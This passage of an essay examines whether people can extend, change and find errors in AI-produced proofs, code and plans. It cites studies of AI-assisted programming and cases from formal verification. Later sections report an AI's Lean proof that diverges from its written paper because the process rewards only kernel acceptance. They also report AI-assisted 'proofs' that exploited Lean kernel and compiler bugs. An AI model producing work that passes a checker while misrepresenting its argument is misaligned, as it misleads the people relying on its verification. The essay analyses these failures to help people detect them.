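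The new construction generalizes the grid. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, the kind of number behind the rule about products of sums of two squares. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, remarks that once someone sees the grid this way, they have an algebraic structure that they can generalize. The model replaced these numbers with larger *number fields*, systems that mathematicians make by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. The size of a field depends on a whole number f, which is 1 for the numbers a + bi. The argument then goes roughly like this:

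- Every number in the field has f versions, each of which is a point in the plane, much as the equation x² = 2 has two solutions that obey the same algebra.
- Take the field's whole numbers, divided by a fixed denominator, and keep those whose f versions all lie within a fixed distance of a centre. Plot only the first version of each.
- Call a number a *step* if all its versions have length 1. Adding a step to a number moves its plotted point by exactly one unit, so every step produces many unit-distance pairs.
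- Choose an ordinary prime such as 101. In suitable fields it splits into f pairs of factors, and combining these in different ways gives a number of steps that grows exponentially with f.

The plot then has at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ pairs, where A and B stay the same as f grows. With enough steps B is larger than A, and therefore

$$\text{pairs} \;\ge\; (\text{points})^{\log B/\log A}$$

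with an exponent above 1 that does not shrink as the number of points increases. The hard part is showing that suitable fields exist for arbitrarily large f, but Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had supplied the main tool for this in 1964.

### What people did with the proof

Mathematicians started changing the proof as soon as they understood it. The model had used many different primes. After reading its argument, Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough if its factors could appear to high powers. Alon and colleagues call the original argument unnecessarily subtle in retrospect. One worked example in their paper has an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which only just disproves the conjecture. The same month, Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised the exponent to 1.014. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, Sawin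 describes the gain as about one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. A discussion on the website MathOverflow began the day after OpenAI's announcement, and by June there was a paper on improving the figure further, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

Other extensions went further than raising an exponent. *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (2026) replaces pairs of points with any finite pattern, such as a triangle of fixed size, and uses Sawin's number fields to build sets that contain many copies of it. Sawin and Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, also worked with two other mathematicians on a different question, about the sums and products of pairs from a set of n numbers. The numbers from 1 to n have few different sums but many products, while powers of 2 have the reverse. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had conjectured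 that at least one of the two collections, the sums or the products, must always be nearly as large as n². *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (also May 2026) disproves this, again with number fields of growing size, and gives versions for several other number systems.

Understanding the construction also helped people judge where it would not extend. Erdős also posed a companion problem about how few different distances n points can have. Sawin considered using number fields there too and found a serious obstacle. In the unit distance problem, each suitable prime factor at least doubles the number of combinations that can produce steps, which is enough to outweigh the disadvantage of using a complicated field. In the companion problem, a prime factor of size N improves the count only by a factor of 1 + 1/N, or about 1.01 when N is 101, while the disadvantage is similar.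 For the question about sums and products, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (Lemley and Chew, 2026) proves that constructions of this type cannot work inside any single number field, so the fields have to grow.

Someone who knew only that Erdős's conjecture was false could not have made Sawin's simplification or built the sets with many triangles. But this is not a controlled comparison, because several of the people who extended the result are leading experts, the problem was famous, and the proof was quite readable to begin with. Victor Wang notes that the final argument takes only a few pages for someone with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. The episode therefore shows how quickly people can build on a machine's proof once they understand it, but it is weak evidence about proofs that nobody can read.

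The proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem has been verified but not understood. Marijn Heule followed it in 2017 with a similar result about sums. The numbers from 1 to 160 can be coloured with five colours so that no a, b and c with a + b = c all share a colour, but the numbers from 1 to 161 cannot. He proved this with another enormous search, whose certificate takes up about two petabytes. He reused the search method, which he understood very well, because neither certificate contains an idea that predicts the next limit. The limit for six colours is unknown.

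At the other extreme, Liam Price got a short proof from GPT-5.4 Pro that solved Erdős problem 1196, which is about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. According to Physics World, mathematicians had followed Erdős in starting from ideas about probability, but the model started elsewhere. A new approach to an old subject is the kind of thing people can reuse. But Jared Lichtman praised the proof for its elegance, which gives others a reason to try extending it but is not evidence that anyone has succeeded.

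### Could a bare answer have been enough?

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. His first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. In principle that is one bit of information, but he counts it as more because nearly everyone believed the conjecture and he had never thought of trying to disprove it. A certificate that the conjecture is false, even one nobody could read, would have given mathematicians the same hint.

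Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a single bit might have been enough for the right people. She believes that if the nine authors had pooled their expertise a month earlier and looked for a counterexample for about as long as they spent on the machine's proof, they would have found one. If she is right, DeMillo and Lipton underrate how much a single bit can convey. But the experts would still have found a reason for the result themselves before extending it. Her estimate is also easy to make in hindsight. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields and failed, and he warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is complete.

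Understanding could even have discouraged people. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number field and take more and more points from it. The number of pairs this gives is essentially Erdős's original bound, whichever field is chosen. An expert who did the calculation would have had good reason to think that the choice of field didn't matter, and no reason to try a sequence of growing fields. Tsimerman did think of letting the fields grow but found it intimidating, because there are so many ways to set up the construction and most attempts of that kind fail, whereas the model kept trying.

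### Machines that write the general solution

An AI system can also produce something more general than a single answer. Mario Krenn's program Melvin designed one quantum experiment at a time. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), Sören Arlt, Krenn and colleagues trained a language model to write short Python programs instead. They gave it the first three members of a family of quantum states, each with more particles than the last. In one well-known family, for example, all the particles give the same result when measured, however many there are. The model had to write a program that takes a number N and returns a design for producing the Nth member.

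The researchers could test a program by running it for larger N than the model had seen. When it kept working, they could read it to find a design rule, such as a loop that adds the same few components for each extra pair of particles. The model succeeded with only some of the families they tried, but a few of the rules it found were new to physicists.

The model has done part of the generalizing here before any person looks at the result. A physicist who needs the design for N = 50 can run the program without reading it and lose almost nothing. But the program covers only the family of designs it was written for. For a different family, she could ask the model for a second program, which might not work, or read the first one and adapt its rule.

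Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ravi Vakil and his colleagues used specialized versions of Google's Gemini to study how quickly certain spaces of spheres start to resemble a simpler limiting space. They gave the system an easier case first. Vakil says that they could follow the resulting proof line by line, and that they saw from its structure how a much more general argument should go. They sketched that argument and had the system fill in the details. Vakil wasn't sure whether to credit the idea to the people or to the model, but the step from the first proof to the second depended on people having understood the first.

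People may not always have to extend a result themselves. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture was a generalization of his grid, and according to Alon and colleagues, the model produced it in one attempt. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a multi-agent system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, reached the same central construction in 15 rounds of exploration and wrote a 22-page draft. Its developers started the run after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew that a counterexample existed. If their instructions asked for one, the system began with Gowers's first hint. Even so, a machine that can rediscover the argument could probably produce some extensions of it on request, even for a user who understood neither the argument nor the extensions.

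That user would have to know what to request. In October 2025 Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians were studying the ways to order a deck of cards. They wanted pairs of arrangements that maximized a certain measure of complexity, and a colleague at DeepMind ran a system called AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight, which produced about 50 lines of Python. When they tried to work out what the code was doing, they noticed that it shrank to about five lines if the number of cards was a power of 2. According to Quanta Magazine, studying that case led them to enormous higher-dimensional cubes among the arrangements, a structure that Williamson says had been in front of mathematicians for 50 years. They had not asked AlphaEvolve to look for cubes, because they did not know any were there. If they had only recorded the high scores, they would have answered their question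 but missed the more interesting discovery.

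## Can people change a program or plan they do not understand?

Programmers usually have to change the program itself when a law, a customer's needs or a piece of hardware changes, whereas a mathematician can extend a theorem and leave the original as it was. The classic account of how changing a program goes wrong is Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur, a Danish computer scientist, described a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. One team, group A, wrote the compiler, and it worked very well. Another team, group B, then set out to extend it to a slightly larger version of the language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and group A's agreement to give advice.

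Group B sent its designs for the new features to group A for review. In several major cases, the designs used patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. The patches would have ruined the compiler's simple and powerful structure. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the structure, and group B got the compiler it wanted. Later, other programmers in group B's organization took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

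Naur concluded that programmers hold a *theory* of their program that neither the code nor the documentation contains. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone with a theory knows how to do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Naur therefore treats understanding a program as an ability. A programmer with the theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is. She can also see how best to meet a new demand by noticing that it resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could write down rules for noticing such resemblances.

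In Naur's view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone requests a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought it strictly impossible to recover the theory from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh.

The compiler story is good evidence that very full documentation was not enough for group B. But group B's patches might well have worked. Naur says that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, and that only someone with the theory can tell which ones suit the program. The loss he describes therefore appears slowly, as later changes become harder, rather than as failed tests. Naur also had nothing to compare the compiler with, and ten years of hurried changes might have spoiled it even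 if group A had made them. And people can sometimes get a theory from a text without its author's help, as Heule and colleagues did with a solver's chessboard proofs. Naur allowed for something like this, but warned that the new theory would probably differ from the old one and might not fit the program.

### Extending a stranger's code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on this kind of handover. In the first stage, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 76 valid solutions, 39 of them with AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot. In the second stage, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. About 95% of the 151 participants were professionals.

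The developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, while the others took 173. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the resulting code did not differ significantly either.

This counts against the idea that AI-assisted code is much harder for other people to change. It is weaker evidence against smaller effects. The researchers wanted at least 128 people in the second stage but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of the participants worked in more than one sitting, so many of the times are their own estimates.

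Neither group of new developers started with Naur's kind of theory. They were all in group B's position, with nobody from group A to ask. The experiment therefore compares two sources of unfamiliar code and does not measure how much faster or better the original authors would have been. It does show that experienced people can learn enough about a small program in a few hours to extend it once. Even this finding needs some caution, because only a third of the people assigned to the second stage submitted a valid solution, and the researchers left out the rest. Some of those people may have given up because they could not understand the code, although most of those who failed to finish the first stage had never started it.

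### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

A developer can end up in group B's position with her own program if an AI assistant writes it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied what such a developer learns. They asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it.

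The developers with the assistant scored 17% lower on the quiz (p = 0.010) and were not significantly faster on the tasks. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without the assistant learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them alone.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz, and those who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24%. Those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The best group, at 86%, had the assistant generate code and then worked to understand it. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the people with the strongest grasp of the library asked follow-up questions and requested explanations. The best group took 24 minutes, only 4.5 more than the people who delegated everything. But these averages come from 26 people divided among six styles of use. People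 chose their own style, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

Nobody in this experiment had to change the program afterwards. The quiz shows that the developers who used AI lacked knowledge that would probably help them adapt their code, but they might have managed without that knowledge by asking the assistant again.

Studies of people changing existing code address this question more directly. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), students modified existing programs with Copilot, and those who completed a task had not necessarily understood the code. With Copilot, students tended to do better at identifying what to change and where, but worse at explaining how the existing code worked and predicting what a change would do. Neither tendency remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.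 If the pattern is real, it is worrying because people would be making changes whose effects they were less able to predict.

An assistant that can explain code does not automatically help its users understand it better. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), developers answered four questions about each piece of code, and access to AI made no detectable difference to their accuracy (p = 0.98). Their reactions on a second task, used to measure mental effort, were 11% slower with AI, yet they did not report working harder. In *ChatGPT*, Anderson (2026) watched ten advanced students extend a large, unfamiliar program, five of them with AI. When students were stuck, the AI sometimes helped them and sometimes held them back. Ten people are too few to show which happens more often, but whether a person and a machine together have the four abilities evidently depends on the person and on the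 question.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. He would measure output by counting merged *pull requests*, which are sets of proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Some of the increase would have happened without AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI increased the number of pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

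The share of pull requests that a person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the company's code. If developers needed to understand a program to change it safely, more changes should have gone wrong.

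This is the best evidence here against a large and immediate loss. Still, bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times theirs. The researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. They also note that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

That last omission matters most for Naur's argument. Group B's patches worked, so programmers would have had no reason to undo them, and they would probably not have raised the company's revert rate. The damage would have shown up years later, as it did in Naur's compiler, which took about ten years to decay. This study could not have followed most of the AI-written code for that long, because the share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, only five months before the data end.

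In the company's repositories created since 2022, developers submitted about 44% more pull requests after adopting AI. In older repositories, the increase was only 12% and could have been due to chance. Naur's account could explain the difference, because much of what people know about an old program is not in the text an AI system reads. But the newer repositories also use more modern languages and tools, and He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

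Borg and colleagues describe another study, in which Hao He's team examined 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI tool for writing code. The projects produced code much faster, but the code became more complex and automatic checkers raised many more warnings about it. Complex code is harder to change, though people may still understand it. A count of reverts would not have detected this problem.

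### Translating half a million lines

Developers can also leave nearly all of a change to a machine. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory themselves. Bun crashed because its code sometimes used memory it had already released. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most mistakes of this kind. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust. In May 2026, copies of Claude did it in 11 days under his supervision.

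He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. After a trial on three files, he set up to 64 copies of Claude to work on all 1,448. Two other copies reviewed each piece of new code, with instructions to assume it was wrong and find out why. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that none of it compiled at first. Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours. Most of the remaining work was getting Bun's test suite to pass. The suite makes about a million checks, and because it is written in a third language, it could test the Rust version the same way it had tested the Zig version.

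By July the translation seemed to be in wide use. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including files from Bun. He concluded that the translation was running on millions of devices.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he had an interest in telling a success story. But outsiders can inspect the released program, and there is little doubt that the translation happened. Nobody could have read a million new lines of code in 11 days, so people can make some very large changes without understanding every line of the result.

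Sumner belonged to group A, though, so the case gives weaker support to opaque results than it appears to. He had written the original and had once translated another program between languages by hand. That experience led him to translate everything at once, and he kept the old architecture so that his team could still maintain the program. When the copies of Claude began to overwrite one another's work, he noticed within minutes and had the instructions changed. Claude translated the code, but the plan it followed depended on Sumner's theory of Bun.

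The requirements had hardly changed either. The new Bun was supposed to do what the old one did, and a million existing checks could test whether it did. A tax program that has to follow a new law has no such tests until somebody works out what the law requires and which parts of the program it affects. A harder trial would be to have someone who had never worked on Bun supervise a change to its behavior.

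Cheap machine translation of code could still weaken Naur's argument in the long run. He advised discarding a dead program and starting again, which was usually too expensive. If a machine can rewrite a program in days, a company could let patches accumulate and order a new version whenever they became a nuisance. This would work well if the tests covered everything users rely on, but few test suites do, and the people who knew what the tests missed may have left, taking their theory of the program with them.

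### Which steps of a plan can change

A person or program can check a plan by confirming that each step is possible when its turn comes and that the last step reaches the goal. This does not reveal why each step is there. Suppose a shop wants to replace a part in the computer that runs its website without taking the site down. The plan is to copy the site to a spare computer, send visitors there, replace the part, then send visitors back. A checker can easily confirm that the plan works.

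Suppose the site, which used to display only a catalogue, starts to take orders. The old plan still replaces the part and keeps the site running, so a checker with the old goal will accept it, but the certificate covers only that goal. Any orders that customers place during the repair will stay on the spare computer. Someone who knows that the first step is meant to give visitors up-to-date information will see that the plan must now also copy the data back from the spare computer before visitors return to the original one.

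Machines can store some of the reasons for a plan. In 1972 Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described a table for the robot Shakey that recorded which later steps needed the results of each earlier one. The robot could use the table to repeat a step that had failed or skip one whose intended result had already been achieved. A similar table for the website would show that sending visitors to the spare computer depends on the first copy, but it would not include orders until somebody added them to the description of the goal.

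After somebody has corrected the goal, a computer can make a new plan instead of modifying the old one. In 1995 Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved that, in the worst case, making a new plan is no harder than modifying the old one. Making a new plan can be easier if the modified plan has to keep as much of the old one as possible. This helps somewhat when a person does not understand the old plan. But people often have to keep most of it because they have already hired the staff and booked the lorries.

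In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju studied how 248 people supervised AI agents on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation one action at a time. The researchers tested the effects of letting users edit the plan and letting them intervene as the agent carried it out. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users were involved in carrying it out, but users too readily trusted plans that merely looked plausible.

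The participants already knew roughly how to book a flight, so they understood the subject much better than most users of an opaque plan would. Being able to edit a plan was evidently not enough for them to judge it well. The experiment used a model that was already old, and it tested whether people could supervise a plan for a fixed task, not whether they could revise a good plan after the task had changed.

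### Insight and numbers

The operations researcher Arthur Geoffrion argued in 1976 that the purpose of mathematical planning models is insight, not numbers. A company might use a large model to decide where to put its warehouses and receive a list of ten sites, with a guarantee that no other choice is cheaper. Geoffrion thought the managers should also know why ten sites were best. He recommended building a second model simple enough to solve by hand, using it to predict how the large model would behave, and testing those predictions on the large model.

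A simple model of the warehouse problem shows what he had in mind. Suppose that customers live evenly across a region, and that each warehouse costs f a year and serves an area A. With small areas the company pays for many warehouses, and with large ones its lorries drive further. The average distance to a customer grows with the square root of the area, so the yearly cost per square mile is

$$\frac{f}{A} + c\sqrt{A}$$

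where c depends on demand and on the price of transport. The total is lowest when the company spends exactly twice as much on transport as on warehouses.

Suppose the company then fails to get two of its ten sites. With eight warehouses, each serves an area 25% larger. Spending on warehouses falls by 20% and spending on transport rises by about 12%, but the total cost rises by only 1.2%. With five warehouses, the total would rise by about 11%. A manager who knows this can give up a site or two without much worry, because the exact number of warehouses is one of the less important parts of the plan.

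A manager without this insight could run the large model again with only eight sites and get a more accurate answer. That might have been slow and expensive in 1976, but it is often quick today, so this part of Geoffrion's case is now weaker. He also based his advice on experience, not an experiment. The simple model is still useful when managers must decide which of many possible changes to try, or when they are negotiating and cannot stop to run the large one.

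Some certificates contain part of the insight Geoffrion wanted. If all the costs and limits in a plan are simple proportions, a computer can prove that the plan is the cheapest possible by producing a list of prices, one for each limit. The planner can also use these prices to decide what to change, because they show how much she would save by relaxing each limit slightly. If the price on lorry space is £40 per cubic metre, one more cubic metre would save £40, and if the price is zero, extra space would save nothing. However, the prices hold only for small changes, and there is generally no such simple list when the plan includes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a warehouse.

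## Can people find errors in results they do not understand?

A checker would accept the plan for repairing the shop's computer even though the plan loses customers' orders, because nobody included keeping them in the stated goal. Machine-checked proofs can have a similar problem. The kernel has confirmed every step, so the reasoning is very unlikely to contain a mistake, but there may be one in the formal statement of the theorem, the accompanying paper, the axioms the proof assumes, or the checker. If the argument from abilities is right, people who don't understand a result should be bad at noticing these errors, even when the errors resemble ones people have made before.

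### Zeros, empty sets and quantifiers

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, imagine an AI system that sets to work on Fermat's last theorem. The theorem is that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

Mathematicians who state Fermat's last theorem for natural numbers are counting from 1, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If a is 0 and b and c are both 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ holds for every n above 2. For n = 3, it gives 0 + 8 = 8. A system that used these values would seem to have disproved the theorem, and Lean's kernel would rightly accept its proof.

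Anyone would soon notice this mistake, because the conclusion contradicts a famous theorem and the supposed solution is easy to read. A mistake is harder to notice when the conclusion looks right. In an example from *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), n is defined as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and r is defined as 1/(n + 1). There is no such n, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r doesn't exist either. But Lean's library defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers to be 0. Lean therefore takes r to be 1 and accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A reader who trusts the certificate would assume that r was well defined.

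Even very careful people can state a theorem incorrectly. Kallel and El Louadi describe an example from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture. The intended theorem was that packed spheres fill at most a share π/√18 + c/r of a ball of radius r, where π/√18 is about 0.74 and c is the same for every packing. In 2017 N. Scharf pointed out that Thomas Hales had let c depend on the packing. For any one packing, c/r still approaches zero as the ball grows, so this weaker version still implies the usual conjecture. But for a ball of radius 1,000, for example, it gives no upper bound that holds for all packings. The two versions differ only in whether "there is a c" comes before or after "for every packing".

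### A short text for a specialist

To know what a Lean proof establishes, a person has to read the statement and its definitions but can skip the rest. Kallel and El Louadi measured how much reading this saves for the ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. One of the results was a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is roughly that two infinite groups of a certain kind must be the same if the algebras built from them are the same. The statement of that result takes up 223 lines.

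Those lines contain 22 definitions that OpenAI's system wrote for itself, and the full release contains 218. Mathematicians have used the definitions in Lean's main library many times and would probably have noticed if one were wrong, but nobody had used these. One of them defines a property of groups by considering only spaces up to a certain size. Somebody has to judge whether that restriction matters, and Kallel and El Louadi think this takes a specialist in the relevant algebras who also reads Lean fluently and is willing to spend several days on it. OpenAI's records described the release as "agent-reviewed", meaning AI agents had reviewed it.

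Within a day of the release, a critique claimed that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property the conjecture requires. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted it. Others found an apparent mistake in its group theory and suspected that a machine had written the critique. Some participants asked language models which side was right. The dispute was still open four weeks later.

Kallel and El Louadi seem too pessimistic when they say that nobody could settle this dispute by reading the statement alone. By their own account, the statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way, so the kernel has already checked that the groups have it. Unless some other definition is wrong or the checker has a bug, the critique must be mistaken. A person could work this out without knowing much about the algebras, though she would still need a specialist to judge whether the whole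 statement amounts to Connes's conjecture.

They also argue that no machine can take over the specialist's job, because to compare a formal statement with what people meant, a machine would need a formal version of that meaning, which somebody would then have to check. They are right that machines can't provide certainty, but machines can still expose many errors. If someone asks for the numbers that refute Fermat's last theorem, the answer will include the zero. If someone asks for a proof that the n in the other example exists, the system will fail to find one. These tests take little effort, but a person who has seen a stray zero ruin a theorem is much more likely to think of them.

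A weaker safeguard is to have other AI systems review the statements. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations, and had relied mostly on AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote people who knew both Lean and the subjects. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and judged that 0% were accurate. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had succeeded only with results already in Lean's main library. Neither needed to find a mistake in a proof, because the kernel had accepted the proofs.

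### A proof that does not match its paper

An AI system often writes a proof in ordinary language first and a Lean version afterwards. Readers naturally take the second as a check on the first, but it may not be one. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a short written proof that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } x \ge -1$$

The proof wrongly factorized the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Anyone can check this by setting x to 0, which makes the original expression 1 and the factorized one −1. When asked for a Lean version of this argument, the system returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong, and a user who couldn't follow it could reasonably think that Lean had verified it.

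Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this sort in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. The paper's lemma is therefore slightly stronger than what Lean has checked. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, but the Lean version uses the extra derivative to make the terms shrink faster.

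The other mismatch is larger. At one point the paper bounds the effect of pressure in terms of a single measure of how large a velocity is. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how sharply that velocity varies from place to place, and its proof uses a substantially different argument. The two bounds are not easy to compare.

This can happen because the system that writes the Lean code revises it until the kernel accepts some proof of the theorem. The process doesn't reward following the paper. If a step in the paper is wrong, a faithful translation would fail, so the system can succeed only by departing from it.

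The study, published on October 6th 2026, does not claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led it, thinks the Lean code does accurately reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatches are in intermediate steps, and the kernel checked the code's own versions of those steps through to the final theorem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, someone who needs only the theorem has lost nothing, but a mathematician who uses the lemma with four derivatives is relying on an argument that Lean has not checked.

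Bastounis and colleagues say that comparing the two proofs by hand is delicate and very time-consuming. They show GPT-6 Astra identifying each mismatch in a little over three minutes, but their prompts named the lemma or equation and said that they suspected a mistranslation. Someone who didn't know where to look would first have had to suspect that the two versions might differ, and then search the whole proof.

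### An extra axiom and a faulty checker

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's last theorem that Lean marked as correct. Lean lets a proof run a compiled program and accept its answer, but this adds an axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the false proof exploited a bug in the function that cuts pieces out of strings of text. Staff had found the bug while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6.

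The kernel was working properly, and anyone could have detected the problem by asking Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem, a mechanical check that takes no knowledge of number theory. Most mathematical proofs in Lean need only three standard axioms, so a fourth stands out. Doubting the conclusion would not have helped, because Fermat's last theorem is true. The proof's length would have been a strong clue, since a genuine Lean proof that Anthropic released runs to 13 million lines.

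The kernel itself was at fault in the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 7, for example, you get 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25th 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false, and the kernel accepted it.

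Some definitions in Lean have a parameter that none of their parts uses. When one such definition appeared inside another in a particular way, the kernel dropped the parameter before checking it, so a malformed expression there could go undetected. This was enough to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method would also have "proved" the Collatz conjecture.

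On July 28th Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to Leonardo de Moura's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released it the same day, according to Lean's release notes (2026). The example is now a standing test for Lean checkers (Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*). A later release fixed further bugs in the kernel.

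People who worry about kernel bugs can run a proof through a second checker that different programmers wrote. The best-known one, nanoda, did not have this bug. But Kumar's proof also passed a version of nanoda that was a week out of date, because the malformed expression exploited an unrelated bug there. An up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the overlap was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the second bug.

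Kumar did not mean to deceive anyone for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* reports that he knew about the bug and published the "disproof" partly to promote his company, and that anyone who reviewed it could find the cheat. The post's two writers have bet each other $256 on whether, within the next year, a flawed AI-generated proof of something important will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention.

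Errors of this kind have been very rare. In a 2016 exchange quoted in *Talk on Formal Verification* (Carneiro, 2016), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. But few people then had any reason to look for a way to cheat a kernel.

### Who found the errors

Finding the errors in the statements required knowledge of the subject. Scharf had to see that the order of two phrases mattered, and the critics of Meta's textbooks had to know how the theorems should have been stated. Yet none of them needed to understand why the theorems hold. A person can understand a statement without understanding its proof, as most people do with Fermat's last theorem. These cases support the idea that spotting errors takes understanding, but much of the understanding needed is of the statement.

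Understanding the proof can also help. Kallel and El Louadi point out that someone who reads a proof line by line also checks, in passing, whether the statement makes sense. With the stray zero in Fermat's last theorem, for example, a reader would see at once that the proof is absurdly easy and wonder what had gone wrong. Nobody would get this warning if the same slip were in a definition beneath several megabytes of unread code.

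The faults in the axioms and the kernel were different because nobody needed to know any number theory to find them, although Gopinathan and the staff of Trail of Bits knew a great deal about software. These faults are the best case for leaving understanding to a few people, since a handful of experts can repair a kernel for everybody who uses it, and a list of axioms means the same thing whatever the theorem is. But the same few experts can't check whether statements are faithful in every field, because an expert on fluids can't vouch for a definition in group theory.

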